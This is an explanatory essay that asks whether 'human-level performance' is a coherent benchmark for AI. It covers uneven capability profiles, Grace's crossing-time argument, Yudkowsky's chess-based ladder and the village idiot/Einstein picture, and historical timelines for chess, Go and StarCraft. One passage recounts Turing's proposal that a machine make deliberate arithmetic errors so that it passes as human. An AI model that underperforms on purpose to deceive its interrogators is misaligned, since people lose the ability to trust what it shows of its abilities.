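# Is human-level performance a coherent benchmark for AI?

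## What does it mean to say that an AI system performs at human level?

Human-level artificial intelligence is, roughly, AI that can do what people can do. Many people use the phrase interchangeably with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Others apply it to a single skill, so a program that only plays chess can be "human-level". Both uses treat human performance as a threshold that AI crosses on some date. Forecasters try to predict that date, and companies sometimes announce that it has come.

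Current systems are hard to place on such a scale because their abilities are uneven. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose language model, in November 2026. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it solves extremely hard problems, but complained that it has great trouble working out what the user wants, which a competent human assistant can usually tell. Both are opinions, and Brown's employer sells the model, but measurements of other systems show similar unevenness. According to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index cites a leading model that solves graduate-level physics questions but reads an analogue clock correctly only about half the time.

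An AI system can beat most adults at physics and still lose to a schoolchild at telling the time. Nobody can say whether such a system is human-level without first specifying the comparison.

### Five things the phrase leaves open

"Human level" has a definite meaning when it refers to performance equal to that of a stated group of people, on a stated task, under stated conditions. Few people who claim that a system performs at human level state all of this. They may not specify which people or tasks they mean, what cost, speed and tools they assume, or how many skills the system has to match.

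Whether an AI system performs at human level can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that about five years ago OpenAI gave an early model a test of basic school mathematics. The model scored 55%, and a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. The children's score is a human baseline, which is the measured score of a group of people on the same test that the AI takes. OpenAI's researchers also wrote that a bright middle-school student "should be able to solve every problem", which was an expectation rather than a measurement. The model was nearly at human level compared with the children, but only a little over halfway to the score expected of the bright student. Readers of the forum essay *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* also disagree about which people the phrase refers to. One takes it to mean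 an average person, while another includes anyone from the 10th percentile up to the very best.

Tasks need to be defined just as carefully, because one name can cover easy and hard versions. Exame describes a study by researchers in China and Spain in which models misread clocks especially when the dial or hands had an unusual design. Photographs of clocks on the internet tend to show the same few times, such as ten past ten, so a model may have memorised common pictures without learning how to tell the time. The claim that a model can read a clock might therefore hold for the dials in a shop catalogue but not for a gauge on a factory wall.

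The definition of a task also includes how often the system has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Some of that fall is to be expected, because anyone who is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. People's scores would also fall under this rule, so a fair comparison has to apply it to them too. Because the exam kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrong, it is poor evidence of how common such failures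 are in ordinary use, though it is good evidence that they persist in late 2026.

AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, asks whether a system counts as human-level if it reproduces human behaviour but costs ten billion dollars a year. It would match a person's ability but be too expensive to replace an employee. The group also imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser because it is so cheap, although its haircuts are slightly worse in some respects. If "human-level" requires equal quality, this AI would not qualify, even though it had taken over all the work.

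When an AI system works with people or tools, it is hard to tell how much of the result to credit to the system. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood since 1859. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model. A day later, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct. By Alpöge's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and replaced the step that fails for whole numbers with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain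 had to be, and Alpöge said that near the end it "far outpaced me". Because a mathematician, a model and a proof checker all contributed, the result doesn't show how well the model would perform alone. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, used single questions and no external tools in their test, so that the scores would describe the model and not its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

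The same proof started an argument about how many skills a system needs to count as superintelligent. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk greeted the proof as the arrival of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice. Other users objected that the 17-year-old also had 17 years of earlier training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Even if the proof was sound, LeCun would not call a system superintelligent for one extraordinary skill, as Musk did, when it lacked common ones.

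### One skill and the whole system

A capability profile, which lists a system's level on each of many skills compared with people, separates these two kinds of claim. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in an OECD volume, Hernández-Orallo proposes fourteen abilities for describing AI systems and treats them as separable clusters, so a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

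Let *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₙ be a system's scores on *n* skills and *h*₁, *h*₂, … *h*ₙ the scores of the chosen group of people. The system is at human level on skill *i* if *aᵢ* is at least *hᵢ*, which one test and one human baseline can settle. To judge the whole system, we have to compare the two lists. If the system's score is at least as high on every skill, the system matches people by any standard. If it is higher on some skills and lower on others, "the system is at human level" is neither true nor false until someone adds a rule for combining the scores.

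One possible rule is to call an AI system human-level when a company would pay as much for it as for a worker. AI Impacts points out that a company may pay more for a microscope than for a person, so by this rule a microscope might be "super-human". The group prefers to require that the machine be at least as good as a person at each skill, and notes that the first machine to meet this standard would be much better than people at many of those skills.

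Uneven abilities alone do not set AI apart, because people have them too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best specialised programs of its day into one system. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI observes that individual humans are also terrible or mediocre at most tasks and far better than average at just a few.

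An AI system differs from a person in where its gaps fall. In people, certain skills go together so reliably that nobody tests for all of them. A driving examiner, for example, does not check whether the candidate can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, also writing for the OECD, warns that human tests can mislead when an AI system takes them, because their designers assume that test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A student who solves graduate physics problems can surely read a clock, but the same inference fails for at least the language model in the AI Index. Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence. The term suggests a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do, as Bhatia (2026) explains in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*.

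### A ladder for a single skill

Even on one skill, "human level" covers a wide range of ability. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky divided that range into named steps in *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Each step describes an AI's ability relative to people in one domain, and most of the examples come from chess.

| Step | Meaning | Example |
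|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators cannot do | Computer chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Definitely weaker, with some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Sometimes wins, sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Computer chess just before 1996 |
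| Superhuman | Always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves the result | Computer chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Better by orders of magnitude, or in ways that shock experts | Go in 2017, against masters |
| Optimal | No better performance is possible | Checkers in 2007 |

The 2016 date has the weakest support. It is based on the impression that human-computer teams had begun to lose to computers playing alone, and the entry includes a note that a citation is needed.

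The dates in the table also depend on unexplained choices of opponent and hardware. The opponent is a master in 1966 and 1986 but a strong amateur in 1991, when the machine is a home computer. The year for "par-human" would be different if the opponent were a master throughout, or if the 1991 machine were the best available.

The steps also don't always come in this order. People learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly after a little practice, so optimal play in that game is not superhuman. In a more complex game, a program can shock masters with its strength and still occasionally make a move they can see is wrong. Such a program is strongly superhuman but not efficient, and its performance is jagged even within a single skill.

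Yudkowsky himself advises dropping the term "human-level" altogether. It suggests a human balance of abilities, such as being equally good at conversation and arithmetic, which he thinks AI is unlikely to have. He adds that the term regularly derails discussions because someone interrupts to make this objection. His ladder avoids the problem by staying within one domain, so it doesn't rate a system as a whole.

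### Two early attempts to judge the whole

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Turing recognized that the game might be unfair to the machine. If a man tried to pass as a machine, he wrote, "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic" would give him away immediately. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection a very strong one, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well anyway.

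In Turing's imitation game, human level is both an upper and a lower limit, since a machine can fail by adding too well or by conversing too badly. Turing considers the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic, and replies that a properly programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes. One of his sample exchanges seems to include such a mistake. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Most later definitions of human level require only that the machine be at least as good as people.

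In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes. Under this test, AI programs should be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. His sample list includes computer programmers, paralegals, dishwashers, roofers' helpers and marriage counsellors. He asked colleagues who might find the test far too difficult what else they took human-level AI to mean, given that "humans do all of those things".

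People collectively do all the jobs in Nilsson's test for human-level AI, but MIRI doubts that any single person could pass vocational exams for such a long list, so the test compares one machine with a whole workforce. MIRI also notes that Nilsson changed his criterion from whether machines had taken over the jobs to whether they *could*, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

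A fraction is more useful than a pass mark because it can rise year by year without anyone having to name the moment at which AI becomes human-level. But it still depends on unstated choices. "Acceptably" sets no standard of quality, and counting job titles rather than workers gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople. Surveys of AI researchers later asked about a similar but stricter test than Nilsson's, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

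Some people think human level is a real but brief stage in AI development, which systems pass through before outperforming everyone. Others think no such stage exists. Some of them argue that skills cannot all be measured on a single scale. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so no comparison with an isolated individual can capture it.

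## Why would the first system to match people at every skill exceed them at most?

One argument that AI will never pass through a human-level stage needs only comparisons on one skill at a time. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made it in *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), her notes for people reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* together online. She repeated it in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015). It runs roughly as follows:

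1. An AI system's skills improve at different rates, so they reach human level at different times.
2. A skill that has reached human level goes on improving.
3. A system is human-level only when it is at least as good as people at every skill.
4. So when the last skill reaches human level, the others are already past it, and many are far past it.

Grace doesn't state the second step. She uses arithmetic as her example. A human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better at it than people, because computers already were. She thinks the term "human-level" is misleading because it suggests a machine that competes with people "on even footing", while a machine that met the definition would seem extremely superhuman to most of us.

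Genewein, Franklin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a looser definition in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report. They call a system AGI when it matches the median person at most, rather than all, cognitive tasks. They still expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are in many respects.

Arithmetic alone supports only a weak version of the conclusion, that a human-level system would exceed people at something. To show that it would exceed them at most skills, and by a lot, Grace needs crossing times that are well spread out. (The crossing time of a skill is the date at which AI first matches people at it.)

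### Why crossing times differ

Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that a basic computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Vision feels effortless to people, but it is computationally demanding and takes a large amount of dedicated brain tissue. There is therefore no reason to expect machines to acquire skills in the order children do.

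Progress on current benchmarks is uneven too. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the AI-testing organisation METR, compared models' time horizons in several domains. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On mathematics contests, the horizon doubled about every 3 months. For Tesla's self-driving software, it doubled about every 20 months, though METR had to measure this by a different method. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks, a lag of about two years.

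The levels are out of date because the data end in early 2025, and METR warns that each benchmark's result is noisy. Many benchmarks had no human timings, so METR estimated them. But METR's more recent *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes AI capabilities as jagged, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

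### How large the leads become

Let *Tᵢ* be the crossing time of skill *i*, and let *rᵢ* be the skill's rate of improvement in doublings per year. If *T*ₗₐₛₜ is the latest of the crossing times, then on that date skill *i* is ahead of people by

*rᵢ* × (*T*ₗₐₛₜ − *Tᵢ*) doublings.

Suppose an AI system matches people at arithmetic in year 0, translation in year 3, programming in year 6 and event planning in year 10. Each skill doubles every year on a measure where "twice as good" makes sense, such as the amount of acceptable work done in a day. The table shows each skill as a multiple of human level.

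| Skill | Crossing time | Level in year 4.75 | Level in year 6 | Level in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Year 0 | 27 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Translation | Year 3 | 3.4 | 8 | 128 |
| Programming | Year 6 | 1/2.4 | 1 | 16 |
| Event planning | Year 10 | 1/38 | 1/16 | 1 |

Under Grace's definition, the system becomes human-level in year 10, when it is 1,024 times as good as people at arithmetic and exactly as good at planning events. If it only had to equal people on average, it would become human-level in year 4.75, the mean of the four crossing times. At that point it is as many doublings ahead of people in arithmetic and translation combined as it is behind them in the other two skills. It would still be easy to tell from a person, because it is about 27 times better at arithmetic and 38 times worse at event planning.

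The sizes of the leads depend heavily on the rate of improvement. If every skill doubled only once every two years and the crossing times stayed the same, the lead in arithmetic in year 10 would be 32 times instead of 1,024.

All four skills here improve at the same rate, so Grace's argument doesn't strictly require different rates. The time a skill takes to reach human level is its starting distance below that level divided by how fast it improves. A skill that improves slowly but starts near human level can therefore reach it on the same day as one that improves quickly but starts far below. Grace's first step holds as long as these times differ between skills.

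One member of the reading group asked why engineers could not stop AI progress at human level ("Humanville"), for instance by fixing an AI's program in its chips so that it could not rewrite itself. In the example, freezing the system would never leave it at human level in every skill. In year 10 it would already be far ahead of people at other skills, and any earlier it would still plan events worse than people do.

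### A longer list means a later date

Suppose a critic points out in year 10 that the system still cannot negotiate well and will not match people at it until year 15. If negotiation is added to the list, the system no longer counts as human-level, although the system itself has not changed. By the time it qualifies, it will be 32,768 times as good as people at arithmetic. Adding a skill to the list can delay the date when a system counts as human-level, but cannot bring it forward.

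A simple model shows how the length of the list matters in general. Scatter *N* crossing times independently and evenly at random over a window of *W* years. On average they divide the window into *N* + 1 equal gaps, so the last crossing comes one gap before the end, at

*W* × *N* / (*N* + 1).

With a window of ten years, the last crossing comes on average in year 8 for four skills, year 9 for nine skills and year 9.9 for ninety-nine. The first crossing gets closer to year 0 as the number of skills grows, so the average gap between the first and last increases from 6 years to 8 and then 9.8.

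The delay levels off because this model assumes that every skill crosses human level within the window. The economists Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they would measure by the computation a machine needs, and let the complexity that machines can handle rise over time. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines can do all of them after a finite time. If there is no maximum, there are always tasks that machines can't do, and no system ever becomes human-level by Grace's definition.

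In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios without a maximum, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Suppose a finite list of skills follows the same pattern, with an average crossing time of five years. For *N* skills, the expected time until the last crossing is then 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) years. That gives 10.4 years for four skills and 25.9 for ninety-nine, so here a longer list delays the last crossing substantially.

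Nobody has a complete list of human skills showing when AI matches people at each one, so it is unclear which pattern is more accurate. METR notes that its benchmarks leave out most of the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also expects the date and speed of automation to depend on progress in the last skills AI learns, which have the least data.

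Some entries could keep AI from ever matching the whole list, for reasons unrelated to its ability. AI Impacts imagines a small group of customers who insist on human waiters. AI could then never fully replace waiters, but this would matter little. Korinek and Suh suggest that society might choose to keep priests, judges and lawmakers human even when machines could do their work. A list meant to measure AI should include the skills of waiters and judges, but not people's preference for a human.

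How finely the list divides a job also matters. Korinek and Suh break down "teach theories of economics" into smaller tasks, including recalling theories, preparing slides, answering students' questions and reading the expressions on their faces. If a system with all of these skills can also teach, dividing the job does not change the date at which AI matches lecturers, because AI must still match them at every one of these skills. But the finer list shows which skills AI is better at before that date, which a single entry for teaching would hide. A system might recall theories better than any lecturer for years before it can see that a student is lost.

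Requiring AI to be as cheap as a person can delay the date further. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which they consider conservative. At exactly fourfold, a system that cost $10 billion a year would take about eight years to fall to $100,000, roughly the cost of an employee. The most advanced systems would presumably have improved a good deal by then.

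### Skills with a ceiling

No machine can outperform the best people at some skills, such as tic-tac-toe, or improve on a form that is already fully correct. Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence in *Superintelligent* allows for this by requiring a machine to be far better than all people in every cognitive domain or, where that is impossible, to perform optimally.

Grace's model needs the same correction. If *cᵢ* is the distance from human level to the best possible performance, the lead in skill *i* is the smaller of *cᵢ* and *rᵢ* × (*T*ₗₐₛₜ − *Tᵢ*). If most tasks on the list were like tic-tac-toe, a system could match people at all of them while exceeding people at almost none. Whether the system exceeds people at most skills therefore depends on how many skills on the list have room above human level.

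Many performance ceilings are less restrictive than they look. Suppose clerks complete 98 of every 100 forms without a mistake. An AI can raise that to 100 at best, an improvement of about 2%. But the clerks spoil one form in 50, and an AI that made 1/1,024 as many mistakes would spoil one in 51,200. An office that handles 500 forms a year would go from ten faulty forms a year to about one a century. The AI would usually do no better than a clerk on a single form, but the difference is large over thousands of forms.

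More complex skills also have limits. Genewein and colleagues mention the speed of light, experiments that have to run in real time, the limited precision of measurements and mathematical limits on computation. Better reasoning will not shorten a ten-year biological experiment unless someone can simulate it accurately. Genewein and colleagues add that such limits rarely settle whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. So for many skills, nobody knows how far above human performance the limits are.

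### When "times better" has no meaning

The same clerical AI was 2% better than people by one measure and 1,024 times better by another. For many skills it is hard to find even one sensible measure. It is not clear what it would mean to be twice as good at comforting a friend or judging a novel.

METR's time horizon is meant to provide a common unit, but it works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR considered the length of a video as a measure of how hard it is to answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This would make the model look enormously capable, even though a video's length has little to do with how hard the question is. METR found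 the same problem with freelance programming jobs, where a job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR suggests that a plain percentage score may be more informative in such cases.

Without a unit of skill, Grace can still say that a system matched people at translation seven years before it matched them at event planning, because that only requires testing whether AI has caught up at each. This shows that the system has passed human level in translation, but not that it is "way past" it. To show that, she could compare the system with the best translators rather than with a multiple of the average. Whether seven years is enough to overtake the best translators depends on how quickly AI moves through the range of human skill.

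### If developers work on the weakest skill first

Grace's 2015 version supposes that skills develop independently. Developers, however, can see which skills lag and concentrate on them.

In the example, the system gains four doublings a year in total, one for each skill. In year 0 it has just matched people at arithmetic, and it is 3 doublings short in translation, 6 in programming and 10 in event planning, or 19 altogether. Suppose developers can shift progress freely from one skill to another. If they stop improving arithmetic and put everything into the other three, they close the whole gap in 19/4 = 4.75 years. With the right division of effort, all four skills are at human level on the same day, so this system would compete with people on even footing. The date is the same as under the averaging rule, because moving progress between skills doesn't change the average.

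Developers who wait until year 6 to move all their effort to event planning do less well. They finish in year 7, three years earlier than in the original example, but by then the system is already 64 times as good as people at arithmetic and 8 times as good at translation. Moving effort to event planning does not reduce those leads.

There are economic reasons to expect some of this. Genewein and colleagues point out that tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them. But effort doesn't move between skills as freely as in the example. Companies have worked on self-driving cars for well over a decade, and the doubling time METR found for them was still by far the longest, which suggests that some skills lag because they are difficult rather than neglected. Developers may also prefer to improve a product that already sells. This objection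 therefore applies best to skills that are still below human level, and hardly to arithmetic, where computers overtook people long ago.

Grace's second step raises a related difficulty because one system must have all the skills. Calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess, but a language model does not automatically have either ability. Developers can easily connect a calculator to the model, but whether the comparison is then fair depends on what tools the people may use. Further training can also weaken abilities that a model acquired in earlier training. If its translation falls below human level while developers improve its event planning, the system has not yet matched people at every skill.

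### Skills that improve together

The leads can be large even if progress in one skill usually brings progress in the others. In the example, all four skills double every year, yet the system still ends up 1,024 times as good as people at arithmetic. METR found a similar pattern in real systems, where horizons for operating a computer grew at about the same rate as those for software and reasoning but remained roughly two years behind.

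The leads shrink only if the skills reach human level at about the same time. Suppose the crossing times were a quarter as far apart, at years 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.5. At the last crossing, the system would be twice as good as people at programming, 3.4 times as good at translation and less than 6 times as good at arithmetic. It would be strange to call these leads "extremely superhuman". Measured correlations between skills are therefore relevant to Grace's argument only when combined with evidence of how far each skill is from human level.

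### "Competitive with a human"

Grace considers a different definition, under which a machine is human-level if it is "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. She rejects it because she thinks "competitive" is hard to define meaningfully, since a microscope that costs more than a worker might qualify. She adds that a machine worth as much as a person need not have the traits that make human-level AI interesting, such as agency or a tendency to put people out of work.

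The microscope is a weak counterexample because a laboratory that buys one still has to pay someone to look through it. A better test is whether employers would hire the machine in place of a person, and a microscope plainly fails it. OpenAI uses this kind of test when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes this to mean that you would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job. A system that lacks a few skills could still pass.

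Grace's reading-group notes give the harder case of farming, which once employed almost everyone and where machines have since replaced most workers. If replacing most workers is enough to count as human-level, farm machinery reached that level long ago. To exclude farm machinery, the definition has to refer to the jobs people do today and require the same kind of system to do them, as OpenAI's roughly does.

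Grace is more convincing when she says that competitiveness is hard to define. In the example, the system equals people overall in year 4.75 if we average doublings, but in about year 1.8 if we average multiples of human level. At that earlier point, it is 3.5 times as good as people at arithmetic and almost 300 times worse at event planning. Any average needs a rate of exchange between skills, and no single rate suits every purpose. An accountant might accept worse event planning in return for better arithmetic, but a wedding planner would not. Grace's own definition needs no such rate, because a system has to match people at each skill separately. Other rules also avoid it, such as Genewein and colleagues' requirement of "most" tasks, which the system would meet in year 6, when three of the four skills have reached human level.

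Grace's definition can be met too late to be useful. She warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies. A member of her reading group argued that a system that is quite deficient in some ways may still be extremely dangerous, so whether it can do everything a person can is the wrong test of danger. Another replied that human abilities combined with alien values would still be a sufficient reason for concern, even if not a necessary one.

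According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems "savant" AI if they are superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere. She uses them to dispute the common assumption that AI progresses in a line from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. The system in the example is a savant for most of the ten years. It programs as well as people do in year 6, so a government that waited for human-level AI before planning for unemployed programmers would be four years late.

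## How long does AI take to go from beginner to better than the best people?

An AI system that has just caught up with the average translator may still be far behind the best one. The human range of a skill is the distance between weak and outstanding human performance. If AI crosses that range in a few weeks, it hardly matters whether "human level" refers to an average person or an expert. If the crossing takes decades, the two definitions give dates for reaching human level that are decades apart.

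### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly uses a drawing that Yudkowsky describes in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life, he writes, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because we deal socially only with other humans. He draws a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, and the last two very close together. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both of theirs. Yudkowsky also thinks there is plenty of room above Einstein, because human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over the meat, not for physics.

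Bostrom adopted the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom suggests that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't rule out a slow transition to superintelligence, but he thinks people should take a fast or moderate one seriously.

Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), shows what the drawing could mean for forecasts. If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. Alexander found this convincing at first, partly because of the board game Go. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat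 the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

The forecast depends on several assumptions besides the drawing. The human range has to be narrow compared with the distance AI has already covered. Mice, people and machines have to fit on a single scale, where equal distances take roughly equal effort to cover. And progress must not slow down as AI approaches human level.

METR's 2025 comparison of domains found none in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which gives some support to the assumption about speed. But Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks AI could one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity that human intelligence may face too. Bengio suggests this wall might explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent.

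### What the line measures

The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay appeared, raised the same objection. One of them, Anna Salamon, pointed out that the line could measure either how much effort it takes to design a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. Einstein and the village idiot are close in design effort, because evolution took far longer to separate humans from chimpanzees than to separate humans from each other. It is less obvious that they are close in what they can accomplish, because Einstein could solve many problems that neither the village idiot nor a chimpanzee could.

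Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two measures would differ as much as his readers thought. He pointed out that anyone can exaggerate Einstein's lead by choosing a measure such as how many times a mind has invented general relativity. He wanted to measure the ability that produces achievements, because Einstein would have achieved far less with the same brain if he had spent his life in an asylum.

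The same numbers can support either picture. Alexander uses the encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is bigger as a difference (5 points, against 2). The drawing doesn't specify which comparison to use. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that no single quantity can represent general intelligence without an arbitrary choice.

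### Similar brains, different abilities

Grace argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that AI might not cross the human range quickly, even if Yudkowsky is right that human brains are nearly identical. The smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else, rather than a better design.

Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. The slowest has a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair, whereas getting from the first primitive car to a rocket car takes more like two centuries. Someone building a car from scratch would therefore be wrong to conclude from the rocket cars' similarity that once their own car matches the slowest, it will soon match the fastest. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet when machines became as intelligent as a dead person,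 they were not about to overtake living people.

Harmful mutations may cause much of the variation in human intelligence. If so, people would differ in ability whether or not intelligence is easy to design, and their differences would be little evidence of how fast AI will improve. This undermines the argument that AI will go quickly from beginner to better than the best people, but it doesn't show that the progress will be slow.

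The human range is often wide when measured by what people do. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum discussion, adds that the median practitioner of a skill is often much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world.

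AI Impacts concedes that it's unclear how common such large differences are, or how much of them comes from learning rather than general ability. The role of learning matters because Yudkowsky compares brains, while a chess rating also reflects years of practice. A reader of Grace's work compares human training with fine-tuning, the extra training that prepares a general AI model for a particular task. If a model plays much better chess after fine-tuning, we learn little from the improvement about how general models differ from each other. Similarly, people could vary widely in chess skill even if they vary little in untrained talent.

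So the two sides may be measuring different ranges. We need the range of trained skill to predict when AI will beat the best translators. The range of talent may be more relevant to predicting how quickly a general system could learn any profession, but no test measures talent separately from training.

### How long the crossing took in six skills

Grace looked at historical evidence in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). Chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner to world champion, and backgammon programs took about two. AI Impacts (2020) published case studies of five skills, and a sixth study covers diagnosing an eye disease.

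| Skill | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
| Go | Already above beginner by 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | About expert, 2016 | 20 |
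| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the clearest scale, because the Elo system rates players by their results. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 points and the best human at 2882, the rating Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Its date for when programs reached beginner level is poorly supported, because it comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Its date for when they passed the best human is 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list. The usual date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player.

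Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki to date when AI reached beginner level. Grace combines two results from 2017 to date when it surpassed the best players. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May, and in October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. She reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half.

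The draughts dates are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers that a program played at beginner level in 1956 because it was demonstrated on television that year. The crossing ends with Chinook, a program that drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. AI Impacts calls the data "somewhat unreliable".

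*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a figure of about 21 years for the computer game StarCraft, although its start and end dates are 20 years apart. The start date is based on private discussions with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have ranked 13th on that year's circuit, so AlphaStar had not yet shown that it was better than the best players. It was also playing StarCraft II, while the start date is for the original game.

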